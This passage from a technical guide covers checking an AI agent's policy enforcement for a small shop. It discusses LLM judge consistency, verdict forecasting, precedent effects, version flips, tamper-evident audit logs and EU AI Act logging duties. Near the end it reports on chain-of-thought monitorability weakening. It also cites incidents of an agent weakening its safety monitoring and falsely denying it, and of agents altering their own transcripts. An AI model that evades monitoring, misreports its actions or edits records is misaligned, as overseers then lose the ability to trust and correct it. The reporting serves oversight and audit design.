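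The result depends on where the single-rule verdicts come from. With verdicts from the full call, the judges were almost always consistent, marking the set as broken when they marked a rule as broken. With verdicts from separate calls, the same judges were inconsistent in roughly 40% to 80% of conversations. So the judges combine their verdicts correctly, and the inconsistency comes from how they read the individual rules. It also grows with the length of the policy, as the rate was only about 10% to 30% with two rules picked at random.

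A long policy may make the agent, as well as its checker, less reliable. According to *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026), several studies have found that models follow instructions less reliably as the number of instructions grows.

### How false alarms add up

The formula has a weakness, because one wrong "yes" among 57 separate readings is enough to make the right side 1. Suppose a judge reads the whole policy perfectly but wrongly finds a breach in 1% of its separate readings. If these errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm on a harmless conversation with n rules is

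1 − 0.99ⁿ.

That is 2% for two rules and 44% for 57. Measured inconsistency would rise steeply with policy length, even though the judge never misread the full text. This could explain some of the growth that Liao and colleagues found.

They tested one version of this explanation, that the false alarms are random, by taking the middle verdict of five runs. This should remove nearly all random false alarms, since a 1% error would have to occur in at least three of the five runs. But the middle verdicts gave almost the same curve, and disagreement between repeated runs stayed roughly flat as the number of rules grew. Random variation is therefore not the main cause.

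But a judge can also repeat the same false alarm in every run. One of the 57 rules is "Use Markdown with LaTeX extensions", and LaTeX is a notation for mathematics. A judge given only this rule might flag a reply about gardening in all five runs because it contains no formulas, and the middle verdict would then be wrong too. If 1% of the pairs of rule and conversation have a repeated error like this, the 44% figure still applies. The study can't rule this out, because the Model Spec comes with no agreed answers to check the verdicts against.

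A 1% false-alarm rate can't explain all the inconsistency, though. With two rules, it would produce 2% inconsistency, far below the 10% to 30% that the judges showed. Accumulated false alarms also can't explain the shifts in single rules, because that comparison takes each rule separately. The judges do interpret a rule differently when it appears with other rules. It is still unclear which interpretation is right, because a false alarm that disappears in the full call looks the same as leniency.

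Answering that requires human verdicts. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) had three models grade essays, chatbot replies and other texts against lists of criteria, and compared the results with human judgments. Between 12% and 24% of the models' verdicts differed depending on whether the model read one criterion at a time or the whole list. But 7% to 14% changed when the researchers repeated the same whole-list request. Accuracy mostly stayed about the same. Of 27 comparisons, two clearly favoured the whole list, two favoured single criteria, and the rest showed no clear difference. The lists had about ten criteria at most, so the result may not carry over to a list of 57.

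*RubricEval* (Pan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) did find a clear advantage for judging one criterion at a time. GPT-4.1 was right about 82% of the time when it judged one criterion per call, and about 70% when it judged the whole checklist. An older Qwen model scored 77% and 70%. However, the researchers chose test cases in a way that favours single criteria. They had four models read whole checklists and discarded every criterion on which all four agreed, which left the cases where whole-checklist reading had already proved unreliable. The shop can't assume from these studies that either method is more accurate, so it has to test both on its own clauses.

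### When the other clauses ought to matter

A lawyer might say that many of these shifts are correct, because under the whole-text canon a reader should construe a text as a whole. Suppose the shop adds a clause that tells the agent to give the payment provider whatever it needs to investigate fraud. When the provider asks for Ana's address, an interpreter that has only clause 3 may see an unnecessary disclosure, while one that has both clauses can see that the shop requires it. The second verdict is right, but the formula counts it as an inconsistency. PolicyGuard's verifier made mistakes like the first interpreter's when it had a checklist without the full policy.

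Liao and colleagues accept that one rule may properly affect how people read another, but they argue that legal systems make such interactions explicit, either in the text of a statute or through a ranking such as the Supremacy Clause, which puts US federal law above state law. In a judge model, these interactions happen without being stated, so a rule that its author meant to be absolute can become one consideration among many.

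The law is less tidy than this suggests. Judges need the whole-text canon because statutes often don't specify how their parts fit together. But judges give reasons, and as He and colleagues point out, higher courts can review how lower ones interpret a text. An interpreter that returns "no breach" for forty clauses may not have mentioned clause 3, so the shop has a stronger reason than a legislature to write down its priorities.

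The whole-text canon also can't justify every shift. *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) tested models that score answers against several criteria at once. Some scores changed when the researchers reordered the criteria or added criteria from unrelated conversations. After reordering, one model, Qwen3-14B, kept all its scores for only 26% of answers to a set of science questions. Chance doesn't explain this, because the models gave the same scores at least 98% of the time when only the random seed changed. Scores could become stricter as well as more lenient. In one example, reading three criteria together raised an answer's comprehension score from 3 to 4 and lowered its factuality score from 3 to 2.

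Liao and colleagues partly answered the lawyer's objection by restoring the Model Spec's five levels of authority, which they had left out of the main test. The top level contains 20 rules that no lower rule or user may override. Even when the researchers ignored missed breaches of all the lower rules, every judge was inconsistent in at least 20% of conversations. The whole-text canon justifies little of this inconsistency, because a top-level rule shouldn't give way to a rule about warmth. False alarms might account for more of it, since a constant 1% error rate on each of 20 rules would produce 18% inconsistency.

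### Changing the prompt, the model or the rules

The cheapest remedy is to tell the judge to go through the rules one by one. Liao and colleagues compared three prompts, which gave these rates of inconsistency with the separate readings:

| Judge | Asked only for an overall verdict | Encouraged to consider each rule | Required to write a verdict on each rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3-32B | 75.1% | 72.4% | 65.6% |
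| Gemma-4-31B | 72.0% | 66.3% | 72.0% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 62.8% | 51.2% | 47.2% |
| Muse-Glimmer-30B | 44.2% | 38.2% | 50.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.6% | 41.2% | 40.0% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 58.6% | 58.4% | 61.5% |

Requiring written verdicts helped three judges, made two worse and made no difference to Gemma. Encouragement made no judge worse but clearly helped only three. Stating the levels of authority in the policy also helped three judges but made Muse-Glimmer and Claude Haiku less consistent.

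Another remedy is consistency training. Liao and colleagues rewarded Gemma when its overall verdict matched the one implied by its original verdicts on each rule read separately. On new conversations, inconsistency fell from 70.9% to 37.5%. The trained model changed 36.4% of its overall verdicts but only 3.7% of its verdicts on single rules.

The reward counts the separate readings as correct, so the model also learns from any false alarms among them. When the researchers used the same method to train a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, it became much more consistent but almost always answered that the reply broke the rules, so it would block nearly everything if used as a gate on the shop's agent.

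*Mitigating Rubric Interference* describes a gentler form of training, which brings what the model writes about each criterion in a joint reading closer to what it would write with that criterion alone. On the science questions, the share of answers for which all of Qwen3-8B's scores matched its separate readings rose from 22% to 59%. On a set of medical conversations, the same model's agreement with a stronger judge, GPT-4.1, fell from 77% to 73% when it read the criteria together, although three other models held steady or improved. The paper notes that separate readings can be wrong and that neighbouring criteria sometimes help.

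Liao and colleagues also kept the same judge and changed the rules. In their RuleForge system, one model rewrites the rules to make them less ambiguous, while another invents conversations in which the new wording is still unclear. They ran it ten times and kept the two rulesets that scored best in training. On new conversations, these rulesets changed 17.8% and 21.4% of cases from inconsistent to consistent, and about 4% from consistent to inconsistent.

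Both rulesets gained explicit priorities. One puts a block of safety and legal rules above everything else, including the user's explicit instructions, while the other puts those instructions first and the same safety and legal rules second. In the shop, the second would let a customer's "just send it" override clause 3. An automatic check on whether the rewriting had preserved the original intent still gave both a perfect score, and Liao and colleagues consider both valid readings of a list that had no ranking. RuleForge had filled a gap in the rules with whatever reduced disagreement, much as a compiler might invent a list of permitted recipients. Liao and colleagues say that people should check every ruleset RuleForge produces and that whoever designs the rules should choose the priorities.

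### Comparing the two readings of the shop's policy

Most of the forty clauses won't need this test. A program applies clauses 1 and 2, and under Cedar's fixed combining rule no number of added permits can soften a forbid. Suppose that twelve clauses go to the interpreter. The shop can check them like this:

1. Take 100 past or invented requests, including the fifty that the privacy officer has already decided.
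2. Have the interpreter judge each request under each clause alone, along with any definitions and priorities the clause depends on. Then have it judge the request under the whole policy, with a verdict on every clause. With five runs of each reading, this takes 6,500 calls, or $130 at 2 cents a call.
3. Compare the verdicts clause by clause, so that false alarms can't add up, and list every case where the majority verdict changes. Shuffle the clauses and run the full reading again. If the order carries no meaning, any lasting change is an error.
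4. Show the officer each listed case without revealing which reading produced which verdict, and ask for a decision and a reason.
5. Write the resulting priorities into the policy and repeat the test, because explicit priorities made some judges less consistent.

The list might include these three cases:

| Request | Clause 3 alone | Whole policy | Officer's finding | Change to the policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
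| The payment provider wants Ana's address for a fraud inquiry | Deny | Allow | The fraud clause permits it | "For the payment provider's fraud inquiries, the fraud clause overrides clause 3" |
| The neighbour with her parcel wants her phone number | Deny | Allow | A clause about settling problems quickly has weakened clause 3 | "No clause about speed or tone permits a disclosure" |
| The repair firm collecting her grinder wants her phone number | Deny | Allow | Clause 3 already permits it | Add the case to clause 3 as an example |

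All three cases show the same shift towards leniency, but the interpreter missed a breach only in the neighbour's. A shop that looked only at the rate of inconsistency might have made the interpreter stricter in all three.

The officer may also find two clauses that truly contradict each other. He et al. mention a legal canon under which neither provision takes effect in such a case. An enforcement point shouldn't follow this canon, because doing so would remove both restrictions. Until someone rewrites the clauses, the enforcement point should block any action they cover and refer it to the officer.

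Once the agent is live, the interpreter can keep using both readings and send the officer any request on which they differ. The extra expense is modest, since judging criteria separately cost 1.2 to 1.8 times as much as judging them together in Rao and Callison-Burch's tests. False alarms matter more. If each of twelve clauses raises a false alarm on 1% of harmless requests, about 11% of those requests would go to the officer unnecessarily. That is roughly one every two days at five requests a day, but about 57 a day at 500. The shop should reword the clauses that cause most of the false alarms before the volume grows that far.

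## Testing whether people can predict the verdict

Even if a policy gives the same verdict on every run, people may not be able to predict it. The shop can find out only by asking them to try. Suppose its Cedar policy has grown to several hundred rules, including one that an engineer added after a fraud two years ago, which forbids any payout within 48 hours of a change of address. Ana moves house, updates her address and asks for $20 back on a late parcel. The program refuses, and no support worker could have warned her that it would.

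### Fair notice in law

In *The Morality of Law* (1964), Lon Fuller described eight ways a ruler can fail to make law. In the last, the ruler publishes clear rules but ignores them when deciding cases, so people gain nothing by reading them. Fuller therefore required official action to match the declared rule. An interpreter that reads "reasonably necessary" as "strictly unavoidable" fails this requirement, even if it treats everyone alike.

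American courts address a related problem through the void-for-vagueness doctrine. They strike down laws, mostly criminal ones, that are too unclear, because people need fair notice of what the law forbids and because an unclear law lets officials enforce it arbitrarily. In *Kolender v. Lawson* (1983), the Supreme Court struck down a California law that let the police demand "credible and reliable" identification from people wandering the streets. The law didn't specify what would satisfy the demand, so each officer could decide. The doctrine doesn't bind a shop, but clause 3 could have both faults.

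A vaguely worded law can still be predictable, and Kaplow counts it as rule-like once people know how adjudicators will apply it. The shop therefore has to measure how well people can predict verdicts, because it can't determine that from the wording alone.

### A forecasting test

Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, describe two tests of this kind. In forward simulation, a person receives an input and an explanation and predicts the model's output. In counterfactual simulation, the person also sees the output for one input, then predicts what the model will do when someone changes that input. The shop can run both, with its written policy as the explanation:

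1. Collect 100 proposed tool calls that the staff haven't seen, and record the system's verdicts without showing them to anyone.
2. Give ten support workers the policy and the facts of each call, but not the interpreter's prompt.
3. Have each worker forecast every verdict alone.
4. For some cases, reveal the verdict and its reason, change one fact, and ask for a new forecast.

The workers should forecast what the system will do, even where they think it will be wrong. Their forecasts can show which of the two legal faults the shop has. If five workers expect the neighbour to get Ana's number and five don't, clause 3 gives too little notice. If all ten expect a refusal and the system allows the disclosure, the clause was clear enough to them, but the system did not follow it.

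If an interpreter's verdict on the same request varies between runs, that also limits how accurately anyone can predict it. When repeated runs deny a request 60% of the time, even the best forecaster will be right only 60% of the time on that request.

### Correcting for easy cases

Raw accuracy can be misleading because most calls are routine. If the system allows 90 of the 100 calls, someone who answers "allow" every time is right 90% of the time without reading the policy. The correction compares a forecaster's accuracy with that figure, the base rate:

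share of the gap closed = (accuracy − base rate) / (1 − base rate).

A worker who predicts 93% of the verdicts correctly scores (0.93 − 0.90) / (1 − 0.90), or 30%. She might have predicted five of the ten denials, missed the other five, and predicted two that didn't happen.

This is also weak evidence that she did better than the constant guess. She was right on five cases that it got wrong and wrong on two that it got right, a split that could easily be chance. The shop could use more cases or choose a set with more denials. If half the calls in the set are denials, always guessing "allow" is right only 50% of the time, though the result then applies to difficult cases rather than a normal day.

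Forecasts can also be probabilities, such as "70% likely to allow". The usual measure for these is the Brier score, named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier, who proposed it in 1950. For N forecasts it is

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (p − o)²,

where p is the forecast probability of "allow" and o is 1 if the system allowed the call and 0 if it didn't. Zero is perfect. A forecaster who gives 50% every time scores 0.25, and one who always gives the base rate of 90% scores 0.09.

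Suppose two workers each favor the correct verdict on 93 of the 100 calls. The first is certain every time and scores 0.07. The second is certain about 80 clear cases, all correctly, and gives 70% to the verdict she expects in the other 20, of which she gets 13 right. Her score is lower, and therefore better, at 0.046. She is more useful to the shop because she can tell which calls to check before making a promise to a customer. People also get the best expected score by reporting their true confidence. Someone who believes that "allow" has a 70% chance expects to score 0.21 by reporting 70% and 0.30 by claiming certainty.

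### What studies of people have found

Few researchers have asked people to predict a model's decisions. None of the studies below gave people a company's written policy and asked them to predict the verdicts on an agent's actions.

The largest study is *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms*, by Popowski, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2026). They showed 1,250 people political posts ranked by one of 25 algorithms. After some practice with feedback, participants predicted which of two new posts the algorithm would rank higher. They were right 85% of the time for algorithms that used a single familiar concept and applied it as people would, and 54% of the time for the others. Guessing would give 50%.

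Technical simplicity mattered less. People could predict rankings in which GPT-4o rated how factual or well written a post was, but they stayed near chance when the algorithm counted commas. However, participants weren't told what each algorithm did. The few who described it completely correctly got 97.5% of their predictions right, so the hard part was mostly discovering the rule. The shop's 48-hour rule is like the comma count in that staff could apply it easily if they knew about it, which is a good reason to publish it. Publishing clause 3 would help less, because people disagree about what is "reasonably necessary".

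Explanations may make people more confident in their predictions without making them much more accurate. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) showed 28 people GPT-4's answer to a yes-or-no question and asked them to predict its answer to an altered version. They were right 61.4% of the time before seeing GPT-4's explanation and 63.4% after, a gain of 14 correct predictions out of 700. Their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5. They did worst when the new question reversed an assumption in the old one, with 36% right before the explanation and 40% after. Support workers would face a similar problem if they saw one denial with its reason and then had to predict the verdict in a case where a key condition had changed.

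A better interpreter won't necessarily be easier to predict. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, collected 19,000 examples of people judging where else a model would succeed after seeing some of its answers. When mistakes had serious consequences, more capable models could do worse on the tasks that people chose to give them. The people who write a model's instructions may also misjudge their effects. In *Neural Transparency* (Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn, 2025), users misjudged 11 of 15 personality traits in chatbots they had written instructions for. This evidence is weaker because the researchers measured the traits from a small model's internal activity, not its replies.

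Another model would be a poor substitute for the staff in forecasting verdicts, though it would cost less. In Hong and Roth's study, a model standing in for people matched their predictions only about 60% of the time. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) also warns that such models can bypass the explanation. A model might forecast the interpreter's verdicts well because the two resemble each other, even if a human reader learns very little from the policy.

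### Examples, dry runs and asking first

The simplest way to make verdicts more predictable is to publish examples with the policy. Under clause 3, the shop could list the repair firm that collects a grinder (allow) and the one that receives it by post (deny), and explain the difference. The examples should cover the cases that surprised people in the forecasting test.

A dry run can supply those cases before launch. With Google Cloud's dry-run mode, for example, staff can predict the verdicts and then compare them with what the engine would have done. At five unusual disclosures a day, the shop would need 20 days to collect 100. Later calls in a conversation may be unrealistic, because the agent continues as if the engine had allowed everything.

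Once the agent is live, people need a way to check the verdict on an action before they attempt it. In Google's marketing example, the engine flags the missing approval only when the agent tries to launch the campaign, possibly after many messages of planning. A tool that returned the verdict without making the call would let the agent learn at the start that approval is missing. Kaplow mentions a similar practice in law, where a party seeks a ruling before starting an activity.

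The shop should make such an answer binding for a limited time, as long as the facts stay the same. Otherwise a worker could promise Ana something that the interpreter refuses ten minutes later. It should also limit repeated questions about one case, or an agent could keep rewording its request until the answer was "allow".

### Precedent and its cost

Past decisions guide people only if later decisions follow them. Kaplow describes precedent as the partial conversion of a standard into a rule. He also asks why a legal system should wait for a case when it could announce the rule sooner. Waiting can bring in more information, but often it doesn't, and it leaves people without guidance. So the shop shouldn't wait for a neighbour to ask for Ana's number if its privacy officer can already answer the question.

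In *CaseLaw*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2026) describe a content-moderation system they built for the social platform Xiaohongshu that decides directly from precedents. A model summarises each new post in a fixed format, and the system retrieves the 16 most similar cases from a library of 40,000. Each retrieved case that is similar enough to the post counts as a vote for its label, and the system applies the label with the most votes. If no case is similar enough, the post goes to a person. When the policy changes, moderators relabel the cases instead of retraining the model. Anyone can look up the cases that decided a verdict, but predicting the verdict is harder because a person can't easily work out which 16 cases the system will retrieve.

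Following precedent also means following some bad decisions. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) quotes the view that precedent sometimes requires judges to follow decisions they disagree with. Past decisions can strongly influence models too. In *Precedent Labels and Facts Shift LLM Approval Decisions in Opposite Directions*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave models a refund or claims policy, a request and three similar past cases. In one request, a customer had played a game for three hours, past the two-hour limit for an automatic refund, but an update had removed a feature the shop had advertised. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash refused the refund in all six tries when the past cases were labelled "deny". When the researchers changed only those labels to "approve", it granted the refund in all six.

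Across 65 close calls, the same change raised DeepSeek's approval rate by 41.7 percentage points and GPT-5.6 Luna's by 32.7. The effect on DeepSeek was only about 9 points when the past cases resembled a different request under the same policy. It was also small for requests that weren't close calls, though the researchers tested those only with the less similar past cases.

Even correct precedents had the unwanted effect of making DeepSeek approve fewer close calls. It approved 55.1% of them without any past cases, but only 44.1% when shown three correctly approved cases. One explanation is that a customer who played for three hours looks worse beside three who played for less than two. Similarly, if a shop shows its interpreter only exemplary disclosures to couriers, a neighbour's reasonable request might look weaker.

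The danger grows if the interpreter's own verdicts automatically become precedents, because one wrong disclosure makes another more likely and the errors accumulate. Yao and colleagues had a model decide each past case again before showing it. On their planned measure, this reduced the influence of wrong labels by an estimated 31% to 50%, short of their 70% goal, because the checking model also made mistakes. It is safer to let only the privacy officer's decisions count as precedents, and to let the officer openly overrule a precedent from a stated date.

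### Counting flips after a change

Everything that staff have learned about the interpreter can become outdated when the shop changes its model, its prompt or the policy text. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends rerunning a frozen set of cases after any such change, including a change in how the system retrieves documents. *RADE* (2026) gives the measure to report:

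flip rate = share of cases x where g_old(x) ≠ g_new(x),

where g_old and g_new are the verdicts before and after the change. For Cedar policies, the solver can compare the two versions over all possible requests, so only the interpreter needs this test.

Suppose the shop reruns 200 cases for which the officer has already given an answer:

| | Old model right | Old model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| New model right | 175 | 9 |
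| New model wrong | 5 | 11 |

Accuracy rises from 90% to 92%, but 14 verdicts (7%) flip, and five of those are new mistakes. All 14 may surprise someone who had learned the old verdicts. The shop should also rerun the old model, because some verdicts may flip between two runs of the same version. Even if no verdicts flipped, the true flip rate could be as high as about 1.5%, so the shop should add fresh cases alongside the fixed ones.

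Recent model updates have caused large shifts in models' judgments, though most of the evidence comes from grading. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, had old and new versions of three open-weight models score research proposals. Between versions, 37%, 39% and 59% of the proposals in the top 30% were replaced, although some of that turnover was ordinary variation between runs. After its upgrade, one model gave 93% of the proposals the same score. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) found that all five updates it tested changed how severely models scored essays, but not in a consistent direction, so the shop can't assume that a newer model will be stricter.

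Content moderation is closer to the shop's problem. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) compared Gemma 4, Gemini 3.5 and GPT-5.6 and found that their decisions mostly agreed, but some differences were systematic. Of the posts that Gemma labelled intolerant or threatening, Gemini labelled many as merely rude and a few as safe. Yu and colleagues report that PolicyGuard's verifier, which checks tool calls, does worse when its model is replaced.

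The shop would save work if it could predict which verdicts an update will break. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) examined signals such as the model's confidence and how much its output had changed, and none worked everywhere. The shop therefore has to rerun the cases and inspect every verdict that changes. It can then publish those verdicts and ask staff to predict the verdicts in similar cases again.

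It should also rerun the set on a schedule, because a provider may change a model without telling its customers. In *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025) repeatedly tested models from OpenAI and DeepSeek on more than 400 social issues and could detect unannounced changes in company policy.

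## Keeping records an auditor can check

Rerunning test cases shows only how the shop's interpreter behaves today. To establish what happened to Ana's refund last December, under an older policy and perhaps a different model, an auditor needs a record that the shop's own systems wrote at the time.

### What one record must hold

| Part of the record | What an auditor uses it for |
|---|---|
| The proposed call, its arguments and the time | Matching the verdict to a payment or message |
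| The agent and the customer | Finding out who acted, and for whom |
| Each fact and its source | Checking the fact, and spotting facts that came only from the agent |
| The policy version | Applying that day's text, not today's |
| The model, its settings and the prompt version, if a model decided | Running the same interpreter again |
| The verdict and the stated reason | Comparing them with the policy |
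| Any override, with the person's name and reason | Separating the system's mistakes from people's |

An override occurs when a person changes the verdict without changing the facts. For example, if a support lead releases a denied refund with no approval in the register, the record should keep the original denial beside the override. If a manager instead enters an approval and the agent proposes the refund again, that is not an override. The second call gets its own record, which includes the approval as one of its facts.

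Some verdicts depend on earlier calls, so the record has to include those too. In AWS's temporal policies, a permitted call that completes enters the session history as a "response", and a call that a policy denies enters it as an "error". A rule that looks for a response ignores errors, so an auditor couldn't explain the verdict from a list of earlier calls without these labels. AWS can also supply the exact timestamp it used to order each event, but only if the customer has turned on tracing. When someone adds or updates a temporal policy, AWS ends the open sessions, so the auditor doesn't have to work out which rules applied to which part of a session.

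### Ana's refund in two records

This is how the shop might record the denial of Ana's first request, with invented identifiers and amounts in cents:

```
record            000381, 4 December, 10:42:07
agent             shop-assistant, build 212
customer          4021         (login token, signature valid)
call              refund(order 17, 14000)
buyer             4021         (order database)
already paid back 0            (order database)
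approval          no entry     (approval register, online)
duplicate charge  false        (payment system)
policy            refunds, version 14, full text stored
engine            Cedar, build 88
verdict           deny
decided by        forbid "clause-1-limit"
override          none
```

The word "online" is included because an empty register and an unreachable one both lead to a denial, but an engineer is needed only when the register is unreachable.

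Now suppose the shop had given clause 1 to a model interpreter instead. For an engine like Google Cloud's, the record has to include everything the model received:

```
record            000381, 4 December, 10:42:07
agent             shop-assistant, build 212
customer          4021         (login token, signature valid)
call              refund(order 17, 14000)
request           "My grinder arrived broken. Please refund it."
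chat history      6 messages and 2 tool results, full text stored
constraints       refund policy, version 14, full text stored
tools             list, version 31, full text stored
prompt            template, version 9
model             name, exact version, temperature
verdict           deny
stated reason     "The refund exceeds $100 and I found no approval."
override          none
```

The second record is far larger, because the interpreter may have relied on anything in the conversation. A clause can also need both kinds of record. If a Cedar policy tests a field called "reasonablyNecessary" that a model fills in, the Cedar record covers only the last step, and the model's answer needs its own record.

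### Recomputing and resampling

With the first record, the auditor can load version 14 of the policy, enter the recorded facts and recompute the verdict, which must be "deny". If it isn't, either the record is wrong or the shop ran a different engine or policy from the ones it named. The auditor still has to compare some of the facts with the order database and the register, because a matching verdict doesn't prove that they were true.

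Recomputing also helps after someone finds a faulty rule. The shop handles 300 proposed refunds a day, or 109,500 a year. A program can apply the corrected rule to all of them and list every customer who would have received a different verdict.

An auditor can normally only resample the interpreter's verdict, by sending the stored text to the same model many times and counting the verdicts. If 96 of 100 runs deny the refund, the chance of a denial on any one run is probably between 90% and 98%. For $2, at 2 cents a run, the auditor gets some indication of how far the verdict depended on luck, but can't confirm from these runs that the interpreter returned "deny" on 4 December.

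Over many records, resampling can still expose a problem. If pᵢ is the chance of the more common verdict in case i, then

expected number of records with the less common verdict = Σ (1 − pᵢ).

For 1,000 records with an average pᵢ of 98%, the expected number of mismatches is 20. If the auditor finds 60, someone has probably altered records, left out part of the input or changed the model.

Once a provider retires a model, nobody can resample its decisions, however complete the record is. An organization that runs an open-weight model can avoid this by keeping the weights. If it also uses deterministic inference, which is somewhat slower, it could reproduce the original text word for word.

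### Whether the stated reason is the real one

Cedar reports that the forbid policy for clause 1 denied Ana's refund. The auditor can check this by removing that policy and evaluating the request again. The verdict changes to "allow", which confirms that the policy caused the denial.

An interpreter's stated reason is more text from the same model. It may be a plausible justification that had little to do with the verdict, or it may omit something that affected the verdict, such as the customer's spelling. Many models now write a chain of thought, a series of reasoning steps, before they answer. This looks like better evidence than a reason written afterwards. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) recommended that developers monitor it for signs of intended misbehaviour, but warned that the method misses some misbehaviour and may be fragile.

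OpenAI instructed 13 reasoning models to control how they wrote their reasoning, and none complied more than 15.4% of the time. The models often wrote that they were failing to follow the instruction but kept failing. This early result was encouraging because it suggested to OpenAI that models might be equally bad at disguising their reasoning.

Later evidence is less encouraging. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) examined how well models solve problems without written reasoning and how well they control the reasoning they write. Better basic training improves the first ability, while reinforcement learning and training on model-written text can increase the second. OpenAI calls both imperfect measures, but expects written reasoning to become a weaker guide as models grow more capable. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute,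 a government research body, reported that many of the properties that let people monitor models are weakening, some faster than it had expected (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*).

Although this research is mostly about catching agents that misbehave, the first of OpenAI's two abilities matters even for an interpreter reading a refund policy, which has no obvious reason to hide anything. A model doesn't need written steps to work out that $140 is more than $100, so the steps it writes may not be how it reached the verdict. The risk is greater under clause 3, because a biased reading of "reasonably necessary" may leave no trace outside the written reasoning, whereas a wrong refund leaves an amount that anyone can check. *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch* (Brodsky, 2026) reports research suggesting that monitoring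 can fail when the reasoning is the main clue.

The auditor should therefore test the reason like any other claim. The interpreter's stated reason was a missing approval, so the auditor adds one to the stored facts and resamples. If denials fall from 96% to 3%, the missing approval mattered, but if they fall only to 90%, the reason was wrong or incomplete. To look for influences that the reason omits, the auditor can change details that should not matter, such as the customer's name or spelling, and check whether the verdicts change while the reasons stay the same.

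Auditors most need reasons for allowed calls, because every false negative is one, but these are the calls least likely to have a recorded reason. Google Cloud's documentation describes a written rationale only for denials, and the first stage of Anthropic's classifier outputs one word, so an action that passes it has no explanation. The shop could afford to have its interpreter give a reason for every disclosure it allows, since this would cost a few cents a day.

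### Who should write the record

The enforcement point should write the records to a log that the agent cannot edit or delete. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had weakened its safety monitoring and then falsely denied doing so. In *Unread, Not Unreadable*, Henry (2026) recounts that outside investigators of an earlier incident found that agents had altered parts of some of their own transcripts.

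An honest agent can't keep a full record either. In Google Cloud's design, the agent receives a denial message instead of the forbidden call, so its own log would never contain the call. The gateway described in AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* logs every enforcement decision. The shop can also keep the agent's transcript, but only as evidence of what the agent wrote.

The enforcement point can't record calls that never reach it, so once a month the shop should compare its "allow" records with the payment provider's statement. A refund on the statement with no matching record means that a person or program has bypassed the enforcement point.

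### Protecting records from tampering

An employee with access to the log could still change a denial to an approval. A hash chain makes this detectable. A hash function turns any text into a short fingerprint, and even a small change to the text gives a completely different one. Each record's fingerprint also covers the one before it:

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, rᵢ),

where rᵢ is record i, H is the hash function and hᵢ is the fingerprint. If someone edits record 381, its fingerprint changes, and so does every later one.

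Whoever controls the whole log could recalculate the chain from record 381 onwards and leave no visible break. The shop can prevent this by sending the latest fingerprint to an outsider, such as its accountants, every evening. Nobody can then change, insert or remove an earlier record without causing a visible mismatch. Records written since the last fingerprint was sent are still exposed, so a busier shop might send one every hour. The chain protects only what the enforcement point wrote, including any fact that was already false when it was recorded.

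### Personal data in the log

A log kept to show that the shop protected Ana's phone number may well contain the number itself. The interpreter's record is a greater privacy risk than Cedar's because it stores the whole conversation, including anything she mentioned about her health or family.

The shop can store conversations outside the main log, encrypt each customer's with a separate key, and put only a fingerprint of the encrypted file in the chain. To erase Ana's data, it destroys her key. The chain stays intact, but nobody can resample her verdicts any more. A plain fingerprint of her phone number would not hide it, because a computer can quickly try all ten billion ten-digit numbers and find the match.

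How long to keep a conversation depends on how long someone may need to check the verdict. If the grinder has a two-year warranty, a dispute could arise in month 23. The shop might keep the short formal records for the whole period and most conversations for a year, accepting that it can't resample interpreter verdicts older than that. It could keep the conversations in disputed cases longer.

### What law and official guidance require

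The European Union's AI Act has the most detailed logging rules, but they apply only to systems it classes as high-risk. Article 12 requires these systems to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial changes to the system, monitor it once it is on the market, and supervise its operation.

Article 12 specifies log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition at a distance. Those logs must cover when each use began and ended, the database searched, the input that produced a match, and the people who verified the result. According to a guide from the appliedAI Institute, the Act doesn't specify which data other systems should record. A company could therefore keep extensive logs and still be unable to reconstruct a particular verdict.

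Article 19 requires providers, the companies that develop a system or put their name on it, to keep the logs they control for as long as suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law, especially data protection law, provides otherwise. BAUER GROUP's *Record-Keeping*, a company's draft compliance guide, gives the same minimum for deployers, the organisations that use a system. Technical documentation must be kept for ten years, according to a guide by the software vendor Flux Point Studios. The guide also recommends logging only what the three purposes require and replacing names with codes where possible.

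None of these duties applies yet. In July 2026 the European Union amended the Act and postponed them:

| High-risk systems | Duties apply from |
|---|---|
| Stand-alone uses listed in Annex III | 2 December 2027 |
| Products, or safety components of products, under the laws in Annex I | 2 August 2028 |

A system already on the market or in service before the rules apply to it is exempt unless its design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design doesn't change. The European Commission must publish guidance on monitoring plans by 2 September 2027, three months before the first logging duties begin.

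The shop's agent is probably not high-risk. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) says the stand-alone high-risk uses include employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement, and refunds don't obviously fit any of these. Letting the same agent decide which customers may pay in instalments could count as credit assessment, so the shop would need legal advice. European data protection law applies to personal data in the logs whether or not the agent is high-risk.

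The amendment also lets the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body, order a company to retain any data the Office needs to assess compliance. This power mainly covers systems whose developer also built the underlying model and systems that are part of very large online platforms. It wouldn't normally apply to a company that builds on someone else's model.

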